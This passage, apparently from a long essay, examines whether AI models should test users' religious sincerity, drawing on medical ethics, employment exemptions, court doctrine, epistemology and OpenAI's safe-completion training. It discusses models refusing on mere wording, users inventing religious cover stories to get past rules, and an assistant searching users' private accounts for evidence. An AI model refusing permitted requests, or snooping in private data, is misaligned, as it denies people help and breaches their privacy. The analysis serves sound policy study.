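Medical ethicists disagree about a stricter test, in which objectors must explain their beliefs and let others assess the explanation. The philosopher Robert Card defends such a test for doctors, nurses and pharmacists who refuse on grounds of conscience to provide a treatment. Under what he called the Reasonability View in a 2014 paper in *Bioethics*, clinicians who want an exemption must state their reasons, and they get it only if the reasons are good enough. He argues that sincerity is not enough, because a doctor could sincerely refuse to treat a patient out of contempt for the patient's race. Reviewers can also check reasons for factual errors. Some pharmacists have refused to supply emergency contraception because they thought it caused abortions, and a reviewer can check what the drug does without settling when human life begins.

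The philosopher Mark Wicclair objects to modelling hospitals' reviews of conscientious objectors on draft boards. In *Managing Conscientious Objection in Health Care Institutions* (2014), he recommends that hospitals concentrate on the effects of an exemption. Patients must still get information and treatment in time, and colleagues must not carry an excessive burden. A hospital may still ask objectors for their reasons, but mainly to help them work out what they object to and how deeply. A nurse who says she can't take part in end-of-life care might realise that she objects to withdrawing feeding tubes but not to giving morphine. Wicclair does not want supervisors or ethics committees to use the conversation to decide whether her conscience is genuine enough.

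Card's argument is stronger for clinicians than for people who use chatbots. A pharmacist has chosen a licensed profession, and in a small town his refusal may leave a woman with nowhere else to go, so she can fairly expect him to justify it. Someone who asks for help with a religious fast has no such power over anyone. Where a request does affect other people, Card's method has one clear advantage for an assistant, which is better at checking facts than at judging sincerity. If a father says his faith requires him to treat his son's meningitis with prayer because antibiotics don't work, the assistant can correct him about antibiotics without deciding whether he is sincere.

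The reasons people give for a belief are poor evidence of sincerity, however, now that anyone can have an AI write a fluent, moving explanation in seconds. Producing one used to take some thought. Wicclair's kind of questioning would be less affected because it is meant to help the person answering, and a faker gains little from it.

### A humanist's exemption from using AI

Employers have recently had to consider sincere objections to AI itself. Bloomberg Government's *AI Religious Objections at Work Emerge as New Employer Concern* (2026) reported in April that law professors and labour lawyers were advising companies to take such objections seriously. Beyer's press release for the American Humanist Association, *Humanist Secures Workplace Accommodations from Personal AI Use* (2026), announced one successful request for accommodation on 26 October. Mollman's *Can you get a religious exemption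 from using AI at work?* (2026) gives a fuller account.

David Durman, a 45-year-old research administrator at the University of Kentucky, edits grant applications and has been a humanist for about 30 years. The university encouraged staff to use AI but did not require him to. He worried that it eventually would, so in late August he asked the association to help him seek an exemption in advance. He met with the university's Office of Equal Opportunity in mid-September and had the exemption by 25 September. He doesn't have to use AI personally for his work, but the university may still expect him to attend meetings that involve it, work with colleagues who use it, and submit documents through websites that rely on it.

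Durman objects mainly to generative AI, which he distinguishes from tools such as autocorrect because it can take over a person's thinking and decisions. *Man Granted Religious Exemption Against Using AI at Work* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes his letter to the university, in which he argued that replacing human presence and personal responsibility with automated processing conflicted with his duty to put human dignity first. Humanism has no god, but federal employment law also protects sincerely held moral and ethical beliefs. That protection comes partly from *Seeger*, in which the American Humanist Association filed a brief supporting the objector.

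By the tribunals' standards, Durman's evidence was good but not conclusive. His thirty years as a humanist and the careful line he drew around autocorrect support his claim. The timing is ambiguous. He applied before he had any duty to escape, but after hearing about Erin Maus, a Unitarian Universalist software engineer who had won a similar exemption in May. He may have been copying her, or he may have learned from her case that he had a right he could use. He also cited AI's effects on jobs, the environment and human creativity, which worry many people who have no religious objection to it. Law360's *Handling Religious Objections to AI Use* tells employers to begin by asking whether the employee can identify a sincere religious conflict, and notes how common the secular worries are.

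The university could have tested Durman's sincerity further by asking whether he uses a chatbot at home. Mehta (2026) reports in *Atheist wins “religious exemption” to get out of using AI at work* that there didn't seem to be any pushback. A light check made sense because the exemption cost the university very little. Under *Groff v. DeJoy*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision, an employer can refuse a religious accommodation for hardship only if the accommodation would bring substantial extra costs. The university can also review the arrangement if the technology or Durman's job changes.

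Others may want the same exemption for different reasons. In June, after the pope criticised AI, *Don't Want to Use AI at Work?* (Prada, 2026) suggested that he had given reluctant workers "the perfect cover". Even Mehta, who welcomed Durman's success, described religion as "a catch-all term that lets you get away with anything". If AI becomes central to a job and exemptions become expensive, employers will have more reason to ask the questions that Kentucky did not need to ask.

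### Which evidence an assistant has

The care-home nurse discussed earlier asks an assistant for a letter requesting a religious exemption from vaccination. The assistant's access to the kind of evidence tribunals use depends on whether it can see only this conversation, remember earlier ones, or also read her email, calendar and purchases.

| Evidence | Single chat | Memory of past chats | Access to accounts |
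|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct over time | Only her own description | What she said she was doing at the time | Appointments, donations and purchases |
| Consistency | Between her statements today | Between statements months apart | Between her statements and her records |
| Timing | Whether she mentioned the belief only after a refusal | Whether she mentioned it before the rule existed | Dated records from before the rule |
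| Earlier expression | None | Earlier remarks to the assistant | Messages to family or clergy |
| Demeanour | None in text | None in text | None in text |
| Witnesses | None | None | What others wrote to her, but no chance to question them |

In a single chat, the assistant can do little more than ask questions and compare the answers. The timing of a religious claim can sometimes help. If a user begins by asking for any excuse to get out of a vaccine, and mentions God only when the assistant suggests that a religious objection might work, the assistant has good reason to doubt her sincerity. But if she says nothing about her religion until the assistant asks why she objects, it has learned almost nothing, because people often don't mention their faith until it matters.

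An assistant with memory has something closer to a history of the user. She may have written last year, before her employer had any vaccine rule, that she had prayed about flu vaccines and decided to refuse them. That remark is better evidence than anything she says today, because she had nothing to gain by it. Or she may have asked in the spring which vaccines she needed for a holiday in Kenya and raised no objection to them. That counts against her claim, but the assistant should be careful, because she may have changed her mind, may object only to vaccines developed with fetal cell lines, or may share the account with her husband. A blank history is even weaker evidence, because many people turn memory off or have only just started using the assistant.

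An assistant with access to her accounts could know more about her than the FBI knew about Witmer. It might find a long exchange with her pastor about vaccines, or a confirmation of the flu jab she had in October. Such messages are hard to fake later because people write them for other purposes. But they record what she did and wrote, and belief is only one possible explanation for that. She might have had the jab because her last employer threatened to dismiss her, and regretted it ever since.

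Even with full access, the assistant would lack some of the safeguards that made the tribunals tolerable. Witmer made his statements on official forms, could present witnesses, and took his case through an appeal board to the Supreme Court. A user who fails an assistant's test is refused within seconds and usually has no one to appeal to, while a user who lies faces no penalty.

The nurse's case has a partial solution, because her employer will examine her claim anyway. The assistant can help her describe her own objection accurately, decline to invent one for her, and warn her that she could lose her job over a false claim. This approach works only when somebody else will check the claim. If a man asks how to slaughter a sheep and says it is for Eid, no tribunal will examine his claim.

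### Privacy and unequal treatment

The most effective checks are also the most intrusive. A user who connects her email to an assistant so that it can book trains has not agreed to let it search her emails to a priest. European data-protection law treats religious belief as especially sensitive personal data, and in a country that punishes apostasy, a record that someone has stopped going to prayers could put that person in danger. The messages also belong partly to other people, such as a pastor who wrote to comfort a parishioner and never expected a computer to use his words as evidence about her.

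Defenders of testing reply that believers already accept some intrusion when they ask for exemptions. Durman told his employer about his convictions, and Seeger told the draft board a great deal about his. An assistant could limit the intrusion by asking permission, looking only for what the user points it to, and keeping no record. Anyone who declined could still have the ordinary answer. This is reasonable when the ordinary answer meets the user's main need. It is much less fair when the ordinary answer is a refusal, because a person who badly needs help will disclose almost anything. Since most stated commitments would not lead an assistant to provide anything that could hurt someone, it would seldom have a good enough reason to look.

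Unequal treatment is the harder problem to fix, because it can arise even if the assistant reads nothing but the conversation. A test favors people who can explain themselves. Seeger could discuss Spinoza, and a lawyer from the association helped Durman draft his letter, but Witmer left blank the section of his form about the grounds for his objection. A user who writes English as a second language, or whose faith consists of things her family has always done, may find it hard to say why she believes what she does, even though her belief is no weaker for that.

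Familiarity also affects whose claims are believed. Jackson predicted that unbelievers would not credit experiences foreign to them, and the history of American prisons supports him. In the early 1960s, courts were arguing over whether the Nation of Islam, a Black Muslim movement, was a religion, and Mohammadi quotes judges who called it a "cult or sham religion". AI models already steer users towards some faiths and away from others when they discuss conversion. A model could show the same preferences when testing sincerity, and would apply them to far more people than any judge could.

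The best reply is that fluent people from familiar faiths would keep their advantage even without tests. An assistant that credits whatever sounds convincing will credit them most readily, perhaps without anyone noticing. A fixed set of questions at least lets a developer compare the results across religions and correct them. In *Seeger*, the Supreme Court changed the test to stop draft boards from preferring orthodox believers. In *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990), it avoided comparing religions by letting general laws bind believers and unbelievers alike.

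Careful design would remove some of the unfairness. An assistant could ask everyone about their religious practices, which most people can describe, rather than their interpretation of scripture. It could accept short answers and ignore spelling. It could also follow the EEOC's approach and question people only when it has a specific reason to doubt them, so that a Sikh and a Methodist who gave it no such reason would both go unquestioned. But questions about practice would still favour people whose religion involves visible practices and be unfair to people who cannot practise openly. A woman who has secretly left her husband's religion for another may have no congregation or donations to mention, and if the assistant searched the family's shared calendar, it would find her attending his services every week.

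## The case for judging the request and leaving sincerity aside

Defenders of a third approach think an assistant rarely has to decide whether a user is sincere, because most answers are either acceptable to give anyone or too dangerous to give even a sincere believer. The assistant instead considers what the user wants and what could go wrong. If it never had to judge sincerity, it would have no reason to search a family's calendar for evidence of it.

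### Would the answer change if the user were insincere?

Under this approach, the assistant can test whether sincerity matters by imagining that the user doesn't hold the stated belief but the request is otherwise the same. Sincerity matters only if the right answer would then change. Otherwise, the assistant can give that answer without assessing the user's sincerity.

A request for a halal recipe passes the test. Even if the user isn't Muslim, they might be cooking for a Muslim colleague or just like the dish, and the assistant should still leave out the wine.

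An AI can also write a sermon against divorce without knowing whether the user is sincere. Suppose a man says he is a Baptist minister and asks for a sermon arguing that Christians should stay married. If he is actually an atheist, he might be a novelist writing a scene for a preacher, or a minister who has lost his faith and still has to preach on Sunday. In its October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to generally argue for any point of view on request. Its examples include a case for limiting city buildings to three storeys and a case for Stalin as a leader, which the model should write while acknowledging the millions who died under him. A sermon against divorce is well within that range. The congregation may assume that the minister believes what he preaches, but his loss of faith doesn't weaken the argument for staying married.

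The sermon's content could still make it wrong to help with. If the minister wants to tell wives to go back to husbands who beat them, the sermon could get a woman killed, and his sincerity might only make him more persuasive. If he wants an invented statistic about the children of divorced parents, the assistant should decline, whatever he believes.

The care-home nurse's letter fails the test. A sermon argues for a position, but her letter states a fact about her, that her religion forbids her to have the vaccine, and her employer would excuse her only for that reason. If the assistant learned that she had made it up, it should stop helping, so it can't treat the letter as acceptable for anyone who asks. It also can't treat the letter as too dangerous to write for anyone, because a sincere nurse is entitled to ask for an exemption and may need help making her case.

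Defenders of this approach can avoid part of the problem by changing what the assistant provides. It could explain how exemptions work, what an employer may ask, and what can happen to someone who lies. It could also supply an outline with blanks for the belief, how it bears on the vaccine, and any precautions the nurse would accept instead, such as wearing a mask. A personnel manager or a journalist might want the same outline. The nurse would write about her belief herself, and the assistant would correct her English. OpenAI's rule on honesty supports this division of work, because its models should by default avoid misleading third parties such as her employer.

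The outline is only a partial solution. A lying nurse could fill the gaps with a made-up belief, which the assistant would then polish. The restriction would barely hinder a fluent liar, but it would leave a sincere nurse who writes poorly without enough help on the hardest paragraph. The assistant contributes less to any deception, but whether there is one still depends on the nurse's sincerity.

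### How safe-completion training works

OpenAI uses a similar idea to train models to handle dangerous requests. Its method, *safe completion*, judges whether the answer is safe instead of whether the user's intent is good. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains how OpenAI used this method for GPT-5 and why it preferred it to the older method, refusal training.

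Refusal training taught a model to answer harmless requests in full and refuse harmful ones. The model often had to guess the user's intent from their wording. Yuan and colleagues describe two prompts that asked OpenAI's o3 for the same technical details about igniting a firework composition from a distance. o3 fully answered the prompt that read like an engineering exercise but refused the one that began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen". A model that depends this much on wording gives users a reason to invent a cover story, and they could easily claim that the fireworks were for Diwali.

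GPT-5 withheld the figures even when the prompt read like an exercise. It referred the user to fire-safety standards, the manufacturer's data sheet and a licensed pyrotechnician, and offered a circuit template without numbers. Someone preparing a real Diwali display could get the missing figures from the data sheet, so they would lose little by getting the same answer as someone planning harm.

The first of the two training stages is supervised fine-tuning, in which the new model learns by imitating examples. To produce the examples, researchers give a reasoning model a prompt together with OpenAI's safety policy on the topic and tell it to consult the policy before answering. That model then answers in full, gives general information without operational detail, or declines with a short explanation and some alternatives. Another model filters out unsafe answers. The researchers then remove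 the policy from the prompts and train the new model to reproduce the remaining reasoning and answers, so that it learns to apply the policy without being shown it.

In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers and the training reinforces those that score well. One grading model scores safety, *s*, from 0 to 1. An answer that fully complies with the policy gets 1, a severe or definite violation gets 0, and a minor or borderline violation gets something in between. Another scores helpfulness, *h*, also from 0 to 1. An answer can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal clearly and offering useful alternatives. The reward, *r*, is the product of the two scores:

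*r* = *h* × *s*

Some made-up scores show the effect. In reply to a dangerous request, complete instructions might get 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A full answer with a minor violation might get 1 and 0.6, for a reward of 0.6. A safe overview that points to legitimate sources might get 0.8 and 1, for a reward of 0.8. A bare refusal might get 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. The model therefore does best by being as helpful as it can within the policy. Refusal training would have rewarded the bare refusal, because refusing counted as the correct decision.

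OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illegal activity. Under the old policy, a model refused if the user seemed to want advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The new policy restricts answers that would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, a model can now tell anyone in broad terms how car thieves commonly operate, but should leave out details that would help someone steal a car.

Safe completion still takes some account of intent. If a user says he wants to blow up a building, the model should refuse him even general information that it would give other people. The grading models also receive the user's prompt with the answer, so a stated reason such as a religious festival could affect the scores.

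### GPT-5 compared with o3

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5 Thinking and o3 each answered every prompt four times, and an AI grader judged whether the answers broke OpenAI's policies. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers 9 percentage points more often than o3 on dual-use prompts, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and 10 points more often on malicious prompts.

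GPT-5's mistakes were also less serious. On 620 prompts related to dangerous biology, the grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Most of both models' answers were safe, and these percentages exclude them. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policies, compared the models on 2,000 prompts and mostly agreed with the grader. They rated 90% of GPT-5's answers safe and 85% of o3's. They found GPT-5 more helpful in 56% of the comparisons and o3 in 32%, and the rest were ties.

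GPT-5 differs from o3 in much more than its safety training, so the researchers also trained two smaller models that differed only in that respect. This comparison is better evidence about the method, and it showed a smaller gain in safety. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. The AI grader's safety scores were higher for the safe-completion model on dual-use prompts, about the same on benign and malicious ones, and slightly lower on malicious prompts about illegal acts. The gain in helpfulness was much clearer. Reviewers preferred the safe-completion model in 53% of comparisons and the other in 30%. A believer whose request sounds alarming would probably benefit mainly by getting a useful partial answer when an older model would have refused outright.

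The researchers didn't test whether adding a statement of faith to a request changes the answer. Someone could do so by sending a model the same requests with and without such a statement. If the model judged only the request, dangerous detail would be equally rare in both sets of answers.

In September 2025 OpenAI made safe completion the standard style of refusal in the Model Spec, and in February 2026 it retired GPT-5 from ChatGPT. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) used 596 prompts to measure how well OpenAI's models follow the Spec as a whole. o3 complied on 80% of them, GPT-5 Thinking on 89%, and GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, on 87%, so the newest model kept most of the improvement over o3. But the prompts are simple everyday requests, covering everything from tone to honesty, with no attempts to trick the model, so the results are weak evidence of how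 a model treats someone who invents a religion to get around a rule.

### Moral arguments against fixed rules

A user with a religious reason for a request may also argue that a rule shouldn't apply to them. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, moral arguments can't change how a model interprets higher-level rules. The model should treat a moral appeal in a user's message like a command to ignore its instructions, or a clever argument that the Spec permits what the user wants. It should generally decline to debate how those rules apply to its behavior, and its own earlier replies shouldn't change its interpretation either.

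OpenAI illustrates the rule with a man who asks if it is all right that he and his wife enjoy reading erotica together. The model should say yes. He then asks why the model won't write some for them. OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model agrees to write it because he has made a good case that the story would bring a married couple closer. A husband who said that his faith teaches couples to delight in each other would be making the same kind of argument. He may well be sincere, but by this rule the model should also refuse him, and it doesn't have to decide whether he is.

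Judging requests by fixed rules has an advantage over testing sincerity, which favours people who can explain themselves. If a good enough argument could earn an exception, an eloquent user would get exceptions that an inarticulate believer with the same conviction would not. The disadvantage is that a model can't correct a badly written rule during a conversation, even when the user correctly points out the flaw.

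OpenAI also says a model should "never ask the user to clarify their intent" in order to decide whether to refuse. If the intent is unclear and no other rule forbids the answer, the model should usually help. When a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre, the model should calculate it, and asking whether they plan to build the bomb counts as a violation. By the same reasoning, a model shouldn't question a man about his religion to decide whether to tell him how to sharpen a ritual knife. It can still ask which knife he has in order to give a better answer.

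But if the user says he is building the bomb, the model should refuse to calculate the volume, even though the formula is in any school textbook. OpenAI's reason is that helping would implicitly endorse what he is doing. So the company doesn't judge requests entirely apart from the people who make them. A user's stated purpose can lead the model to refuse a request it would otherwise answer, though even a good purpose can't override a fixed rule.

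This arrangement fits OpenAI's reluctance to judge what is moral. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI explains that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, not one for its models to pursue independently. It also points out that a model rarely knows a user's full situation or intent, or what the user will do with the answer, so explicit rules make its behaviour more predictable.

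Critics can fairly reply that OpenAI still makes moral judgements when it writes the rules. Someone at the company decided that a songwriter's copyright outranks a choir's need for the words of a hymn. OpenAI accepts that deciding what counts as "helpful and safe" involves values, and that making a model more intelligent won't settle which trade-offs it should make. It argues that people can examine and dispute a published rule more easily than a judgement a model makes in a private conversation. That is a good reason to have public rules, but it doesn't make them neutral between religions.

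### Sincere believers and general laws

Judges have faced a similar problem with laws that burden some religions without being aimed at them. The leading American case is the Supreme Court's *Employment Division, Department of Human Resources of Oregon v. Smith* (1990). Alfred Smith and Galen Black lost their jobs at a drug rehabilitation organisation for taking peyote, a hallucinogenic cactus, at a ceremony of the Native American Church. Oregon refused them unemployment benefits on the grounds that they had been dismissed for misconduct. State law made possessing peyote a crime, with no exception for worship.

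Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for a majority of five, ruled for Oregon. A state may not ban an act only because people do it for religious reasons, so it could not outlaw bowing before a golden calf. But if a law applies to everyone and has some other purpose, believers must obey it too. Scalia thought a general right to exemptions would eventually extend to taxes, military service and compulsory vaccination. Judges would then have to weigh the importance of each law against the importance of each belief to the believer, and he didn't think they were competent to do that.

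Justice Harry Blackmun wrote in his dissent that the two men's "sincerity has never been at issue". The ruling therefore shows how this approach can burden believers even when nobody disputes their sincerity. According to Blackmun, members of the church believe that peyote embodies their deity, and they can't perform their essential ritual without it.

Scalia conceded that leaving exemptions to elected legislatures would disadvantage less common religious practices, but he preferred that to a system in which "each conscience is a law unto itself". Blackmun's best evidence of the disadvantage came from Prohibition, when the federal government banned alcohol but exempted communion wine. Federal lawmakers had provided for Catholics, who were numerous and well known, but Oregon's lawmakers had made no similar exemption for a small Native American church.

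Blackmun also disagreed with Scalia about which request the Court was judging. Oregon had a strong interest in fighting drug abuse generally, but Blackmun thought the Court should consider only its much weaker interest in refusing an exception for ceremonial peyote. Oregon had produced no evidence that religious use of peyote had ever harmed anyone. The federal government and 23 states already allowed it, apparently without a flood of claims from other religions. Between 1980 and 1987, federal authorities seized and analysed 19.4 pounds of peyote, compared with more than 15 million pounds of marijuana.

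The same problem arises when an assistant judges a request, because the result depends on how broadly it describes the request. If a member of the Native American Church asks about preparing for a ceremony, the assistant could read this as a request for help with taking drugs, which sounds like something to refuse, or as a question about which medicines are dangerous to combine with peyote and when to call an ambulance. An assistant can answer the second question for anyone, and a student taking peyote at a party needs the information at least as much. A developer who wants to treat everyone alike should therefore check each rule against the practices of small religions before adopting it, and look for answers like this one that don't depend on who is asking.

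Scalia's opinion also has a qualification that limits how far a developer can rely on it. Some laws allow individual exceptions, such as a rule that people keep their unemployment benefits if they had good cause for leaving a job. The U.S. Supreme Court had held that a state with such a system needs a compelling reason to exclude religious hardship. OpenAI's models make a similar exception when they accept a shopkeeper's reason for asking about shoplifting. If they accepted unverifiable claims about a user's business but ignored similar claims about religion, believers could reasonably say the rules weren't neutral.

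Many Americans thought *Smith* gave believers too little protection. In 1993 Congress passed the Religious Freedom Restoration Act, by 97 votes to 3 in the Senate, to require a compelling reason for any law that substantially burdens someone's religion. The Supreme Court ruled in 1997 that the Act could not bind the states, but Congress had already protected American Indians' ceremonial use of peyote in a separate 1994 law. Scalia thought exemptions should come from legislatures in this way. Users of an AI assistant have no legislature to turn to. They can send feedback to the developer or try another product, and a refused user suffers far less than someone facing prosecution. But a small religion has even less influence over a technology company's rules than over a state's laws.

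### When the right answer depends on the user's values

Critics also object that an assistant often can't judge a request without knowing what the user values. Whether a woman should leave her husband, or have an operation that might require a blood transfusion, depends partly on what she believes. If the assistant ignores her beliefs, it will tend to rely on secular assumptions, and the FaithfulBench results suggest that this serves believers badly.

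Defenders reply that an assistant can treat values as preferences that anyone may state. A user can ask for advice that assumes marriage is for life, just as she can ask for a holiday that doesn't involve flying. The assistant can then explain how the Catholic Church distinguishes separation from divorce and who could advise her about an annulment. That explanation would be accurate even if she were a novelist or had left the Church years ago, so the assistant can answer her question without deciding whether she believes what it assumes.

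Calling a religious duty a preference need only mean that the assistant bases its advice on the user's own values. The word may sound disrespectful, and the model in FaithfulBench that treated Friday prayer as optional did give poor advice as a result. Once a man has said that he must attend Friday prayers, the assistant should treat his attendance as fixed and help him move the conflicting meeting.

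The reply is less convincing when it matters how strongly a user holds a value. Imagine two patients who refuse a blood transfusion, one because she fears needles and the other because she is a Jehovah's Witness. Both are entitled to refuse, and both need to know that refusing could kill them. But it makes sense to tell the first about numbing cream and ways of coping with fear, and to ask whether she would reconsider. The Witness would find the same suggestions useless and perhaps insulting. If the frightened patient claimed to be a Witness to avoid an embarrassing conversation, she might miss help that could save her life.

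The reply also fails when acting on the value would put someone else at risk. A father's stated preference for prayer doesn't make it acceptable to withhold his daughter's insulin.

### Where one answer for everyone is not enough

Treating values as preferences works when users state a belief to explain what they want or to set the framework for advice, but not when they want an exception to one of the assistant's rules. The assistant can avoid judging their sincerity by giving the exception to everyone or to no one, but it may then have to refuse people with a strong claim, as Oregon did. With exceptions that someone else grants, such as the nurse's, the assistant may also be helping to deceive the person who grants them.

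The approach has mixed results when users offer a belief as evidence that they mean no harm. It works fairly well for the man who wants to slaughter a sheep for Eid. Instructions for a quick, clean cut are of little use to someone who wants the animal to suffer, so the assistant could give them to a Muslim or a hobby farmer without worrying much about whether either was lying. The diabetic man's meal plan for Ramadan is slightly harder, because someone could use a religious fast to hide an eating disorder. The assistant can reduce that risk by including enough food between sunset and dawn in every plan and by telling the user when to break the fast and call a doctor, which a sincere diabetic needs to know anyway.

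Sometimes no single answer suits everyone who might be asking. Some Jains near the end of life take the vow of *sallekhana* and gradually give up food until they die. Suppose an old woman with terminal cancer says she has taken the vow and asks an assistant to guide her through the fast. A depressed man of twenty who had read about Jainism could send the same message. OpenAI has a fixed rule against enabling self-harm, and an assistant that must give both the same answer has to protect him. It can explain what the vow means and urge the user to involve a doctor and a religious teacher, but it can't guide the fast. If the woman is telling the truth, she gets much less help than she asked for with her last religious act.

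## The case for asking more as the stakes rise

An assistant can't check whether a cook needs a stew to be halal, or whether a user is an old woman who has taken *sallekhana*, the Jain vow to fast to death. Wrongly believing the cook does little harm, since the stew is just made without wine, but the supposed old woman may be a depressed young man whom the assistant would be guiding to his death. On the fourth view, the assistant should take the cook's word but require far better support before acting on the woman's claim. People already do something similar when they would lend a stranger a ladder because he says his gutters are blocked, but wouldn't lend him a car just on his word. Supporters of this view still have to work out how much more support the assistant should require, and what kind.

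### How sure the assistant needs to be

Suppose the assistant can either grant a request or give the ordinary answer. Let *p* be the probability that the user is sincere. Let *V*ₛ be the value of granting the request to a sincere user and *V*ᵢ the value of granting it to an insincere one, each compared with the ordinary answer. A positive value means that granting the request turns out better.

If both values are positive, the assistant should grant the request, and if both are negative, it shouldn't. Neither decision depends on *p*. A stated belief can earn the user a different answer only when *V*ₛ is positive and *V*ᵢ is negative. The expected value of granting the request is then *p* × *V*ₛ + (1 − *p*) × *V*ᵢ, which is above zero when

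*p* > −*V*ᵢ / (*V*ₛ − *V*ᵢ)

The table keeps the benefit to a sincere user at 10 and makes the cost of a mistake steadily worse.

| *V*ₛ | *V*ᵢ | Calculation | Grant if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −2 | 2 / 12 | about 0.17 |
| 10 | −90 | 90 / 100 | 0.90 |
| 10 | −990 | 990 / 1,000 | 0.99 |

The numbers are only illustrative. Roughly, a loss of 2 might represent a nuisance, 90 a deceived employer, and 990 a lasting injury. The assistant should help in the first row even if it thinks the user is probably lying, but decline in the last row even if it is 95% sure the user is sincere.

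The threshold depends on the possible benefit as well as the possible harm. If a sincere user would gain 90 instead of 10, and a liar could cause a loss of 90, the assistant needs only a 0.5 probability that the user is sincere. An assistant that considered only the harm a liar might do would therefore refuse too many believers with a serious need.

Sometimes *V*ₛ is the negative value, as with the father who thinks prayer has healed his diabetic daughter. Asking him to prove his faith would make no sense, because a more convincing reply would give the AI more reason to refuse.

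An assistant can't tell from a chat whether *p* is 0.90 or 0.99, so the formula is more useful for comparing requests than for deciding a single one. It also shows why changing the answer often works better than questioning the user. If the assistant leaves out one risky detail, the benefit to a sincere user might drop from 10 to 8 and the possible loss from 90 to 2, which would lower the threshold from 0.90 to 0.20. OpenAI's safe-completion training encourages such answers by penalising serious violations more than minor ones.

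### How courts set the standard of proof

American courts also require more certainty when a mistake would do more damage. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how strong the evidence must be before a state can confine someone to a mental hospital indefinitely. Frank Addington's mother had sought his commitment after he was arrested for threatening her. He admitted that he was mentally ill but denied being dangerous.

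Chief Justice Warren Burger described three standards of proof. In an ordinary dispute over money, a claimant wins by showing that the claim is more likely true than not, so the two sides share the risk of a mistake about equally. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt, because society would rather bear almost all of that risk than convict an innocent person. The "clear and convincing" standard falls between these two, and courts require it before the government can deport someone.

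The lowest standard matches the formula exactly, because the formula sets the threshold at 0.5 when a mistake in either direction does equal harm. The two higher standards have no agreed figures, and Burger admitted that no studies had directly tested whether jurors understand the differences.

The Court chose the middle standard in Addington. Losing one's liberty is worse than losing money, so "more likely than not" was too weak. But the Court doubted that a state could ever prove beyond a reasonable doubt that someone was both mentally ill and dangerous, because psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain. Requiring that criminal standard might have kept very ill people from getting treatment. An assistant judging religious sincerity in a chat faces the same problem. If it needs to be 99% sure and nothing a user could type would make it that sure, its real policy is to refuse everyone. It would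 do better to admit this than to question people who have no chance of passing.

High stakes can also be a reason to ask for less, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cooper v. Oklahoma* (1996) shows. Cooper, who was on trial for murder, talked to an imaginary spirit and refused to change out of his prison overalls, saying other clothes burned him. Oklahoma would try him unless he proved by clear and convincing evidence that he was unfit to stand trial. The state's highest criminal court defended this standard partly by arguing that fakers can be hard to detect.

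The justices unanimously rejected the stricter standard. They accepted that Cooper should have to prove his claim, but only to the point of showing that it was more likely true than not. A stricter standard, Justice John Paul Stevens wrote, "does not decrease the risk of error, but simply reallocates that risk". Trying a man who can't help his lawyer threatens the fairness of the whole trial, whereas a state that wrongly believes a faker can usually correct the mistake later.

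If a developer worried about invented religions has an assistant ask for more evidence, the assistant will turn away more liars, but also more believers who can't supply it. This is worthwhile when a liar could badly hurt someone and a refused believer would lose little, but not when the believer urgently needs help and the assistant could easily correct a mistaken answer.

### Whether higher stakes change what a person knows

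Some philosophers go further and argue that the stakes affect whether a person knows something, not only what she should do about it. Fantl and McGrath (2002), in *Evidence, Pragmatics, and Justification*, imagine a traveller waiting at a Boston station who asks a stranger whether the train stops at the small towns on the line. The stranger says it does, and that the ticket office told him so. If the traveller is on holiday and hardly cares, the stranger's word seems enough for her to know that the train stops in Foxboro. If her career depends on reaching Foxboro on time, the same evidence no longer seems enough, and she ought to check.

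Fantl and McGrath support this intuition with an argument about action. Suppose the traveller knows that the train stops in Foxboro and that, if it does, boarding is the best thing she can do. She can then infer that boarding is best, so it is rational for her to board. If boarding without checking would be irrational, she must lack one of those two pieces of knowledge. She clearly knows that boarding is best if the train stops in Foxboro, so she does not know that it stops there.

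Jason Stanley defended a similar view in his 2005 book *Knowledge and Practical Interests*. According to Duncan Pritchard's review, Stanley held that whether a true belief counts as knowledge depends partly on what is at stake for the believer. Pritchard objected with an example from his flat, where electricians were replacing the wiring. A mistake about whether the power was off could have killed them. Yet if one of them had just checked the switch and was about to touch a wire, it would be very odd for him to say he didn't know the power was off. Pritchard suggested a possible reply, that electricians' training and routine checks give them enough evidence even when the danger is great.

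Surveys of ordinary people give mixed results on whether the stakes affect judgments about knowledge. Rose, Machery, Stich and colleagues (2019) gave 4,504 people in 15 countries a story about someone who thinks a bank will be open, with either little or a great deal depending on it. The stakes made no difference to whether people said the character knew. Shurakov (2025), in *The Stakes Effect*, found that raising the stakes did make people more likely to take back an earlier claim to know. *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions* (2025) may explain part of the disagreement. In a study of 17 populations in 11 countries, the stakes had an effect when the researchers asked how much evidence someone would need to know, but not when they fixed the evidence and asked whether the person knew.

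An assistant doesn't have to settle this dispute. The philosopher Richard Foley, whose position Fantl and McGrath discuss, thinks higher stakes don't affect whether a belief is rational, but do lead a responsible person to check more. On both his view and theirs, the traveller should check the timetable. Foley's view also lets an assistant decline more courteously, by telling a user that it doesn't doubt her word but that the possible injury is too serious to rely on anyone's word alone.

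When the stakes are extreme, no realistic amount of evidence is enough. In a later paper, Fantl and McGrath imagine a bet that pays one euro if today is Tuesday and ends the world if it isn't. Taking the bet would be irrational even on a day when everyone would say they knew it was Tuesday. A request for help with a nerve agent is similar. The threshold is so close to 1 that estimating the user's sincerity would waste effort, and a fixed ban gives the same result more reliably.

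### Advice on one fast for three people

An assistant could easily misuse this approach by asking for more proof of faith whenever a request looked dangerous. Other questions are usually more useful, for example when someone asks for help with the Ramadan fast, which means going without food or water from dawn to sunset for about a month.

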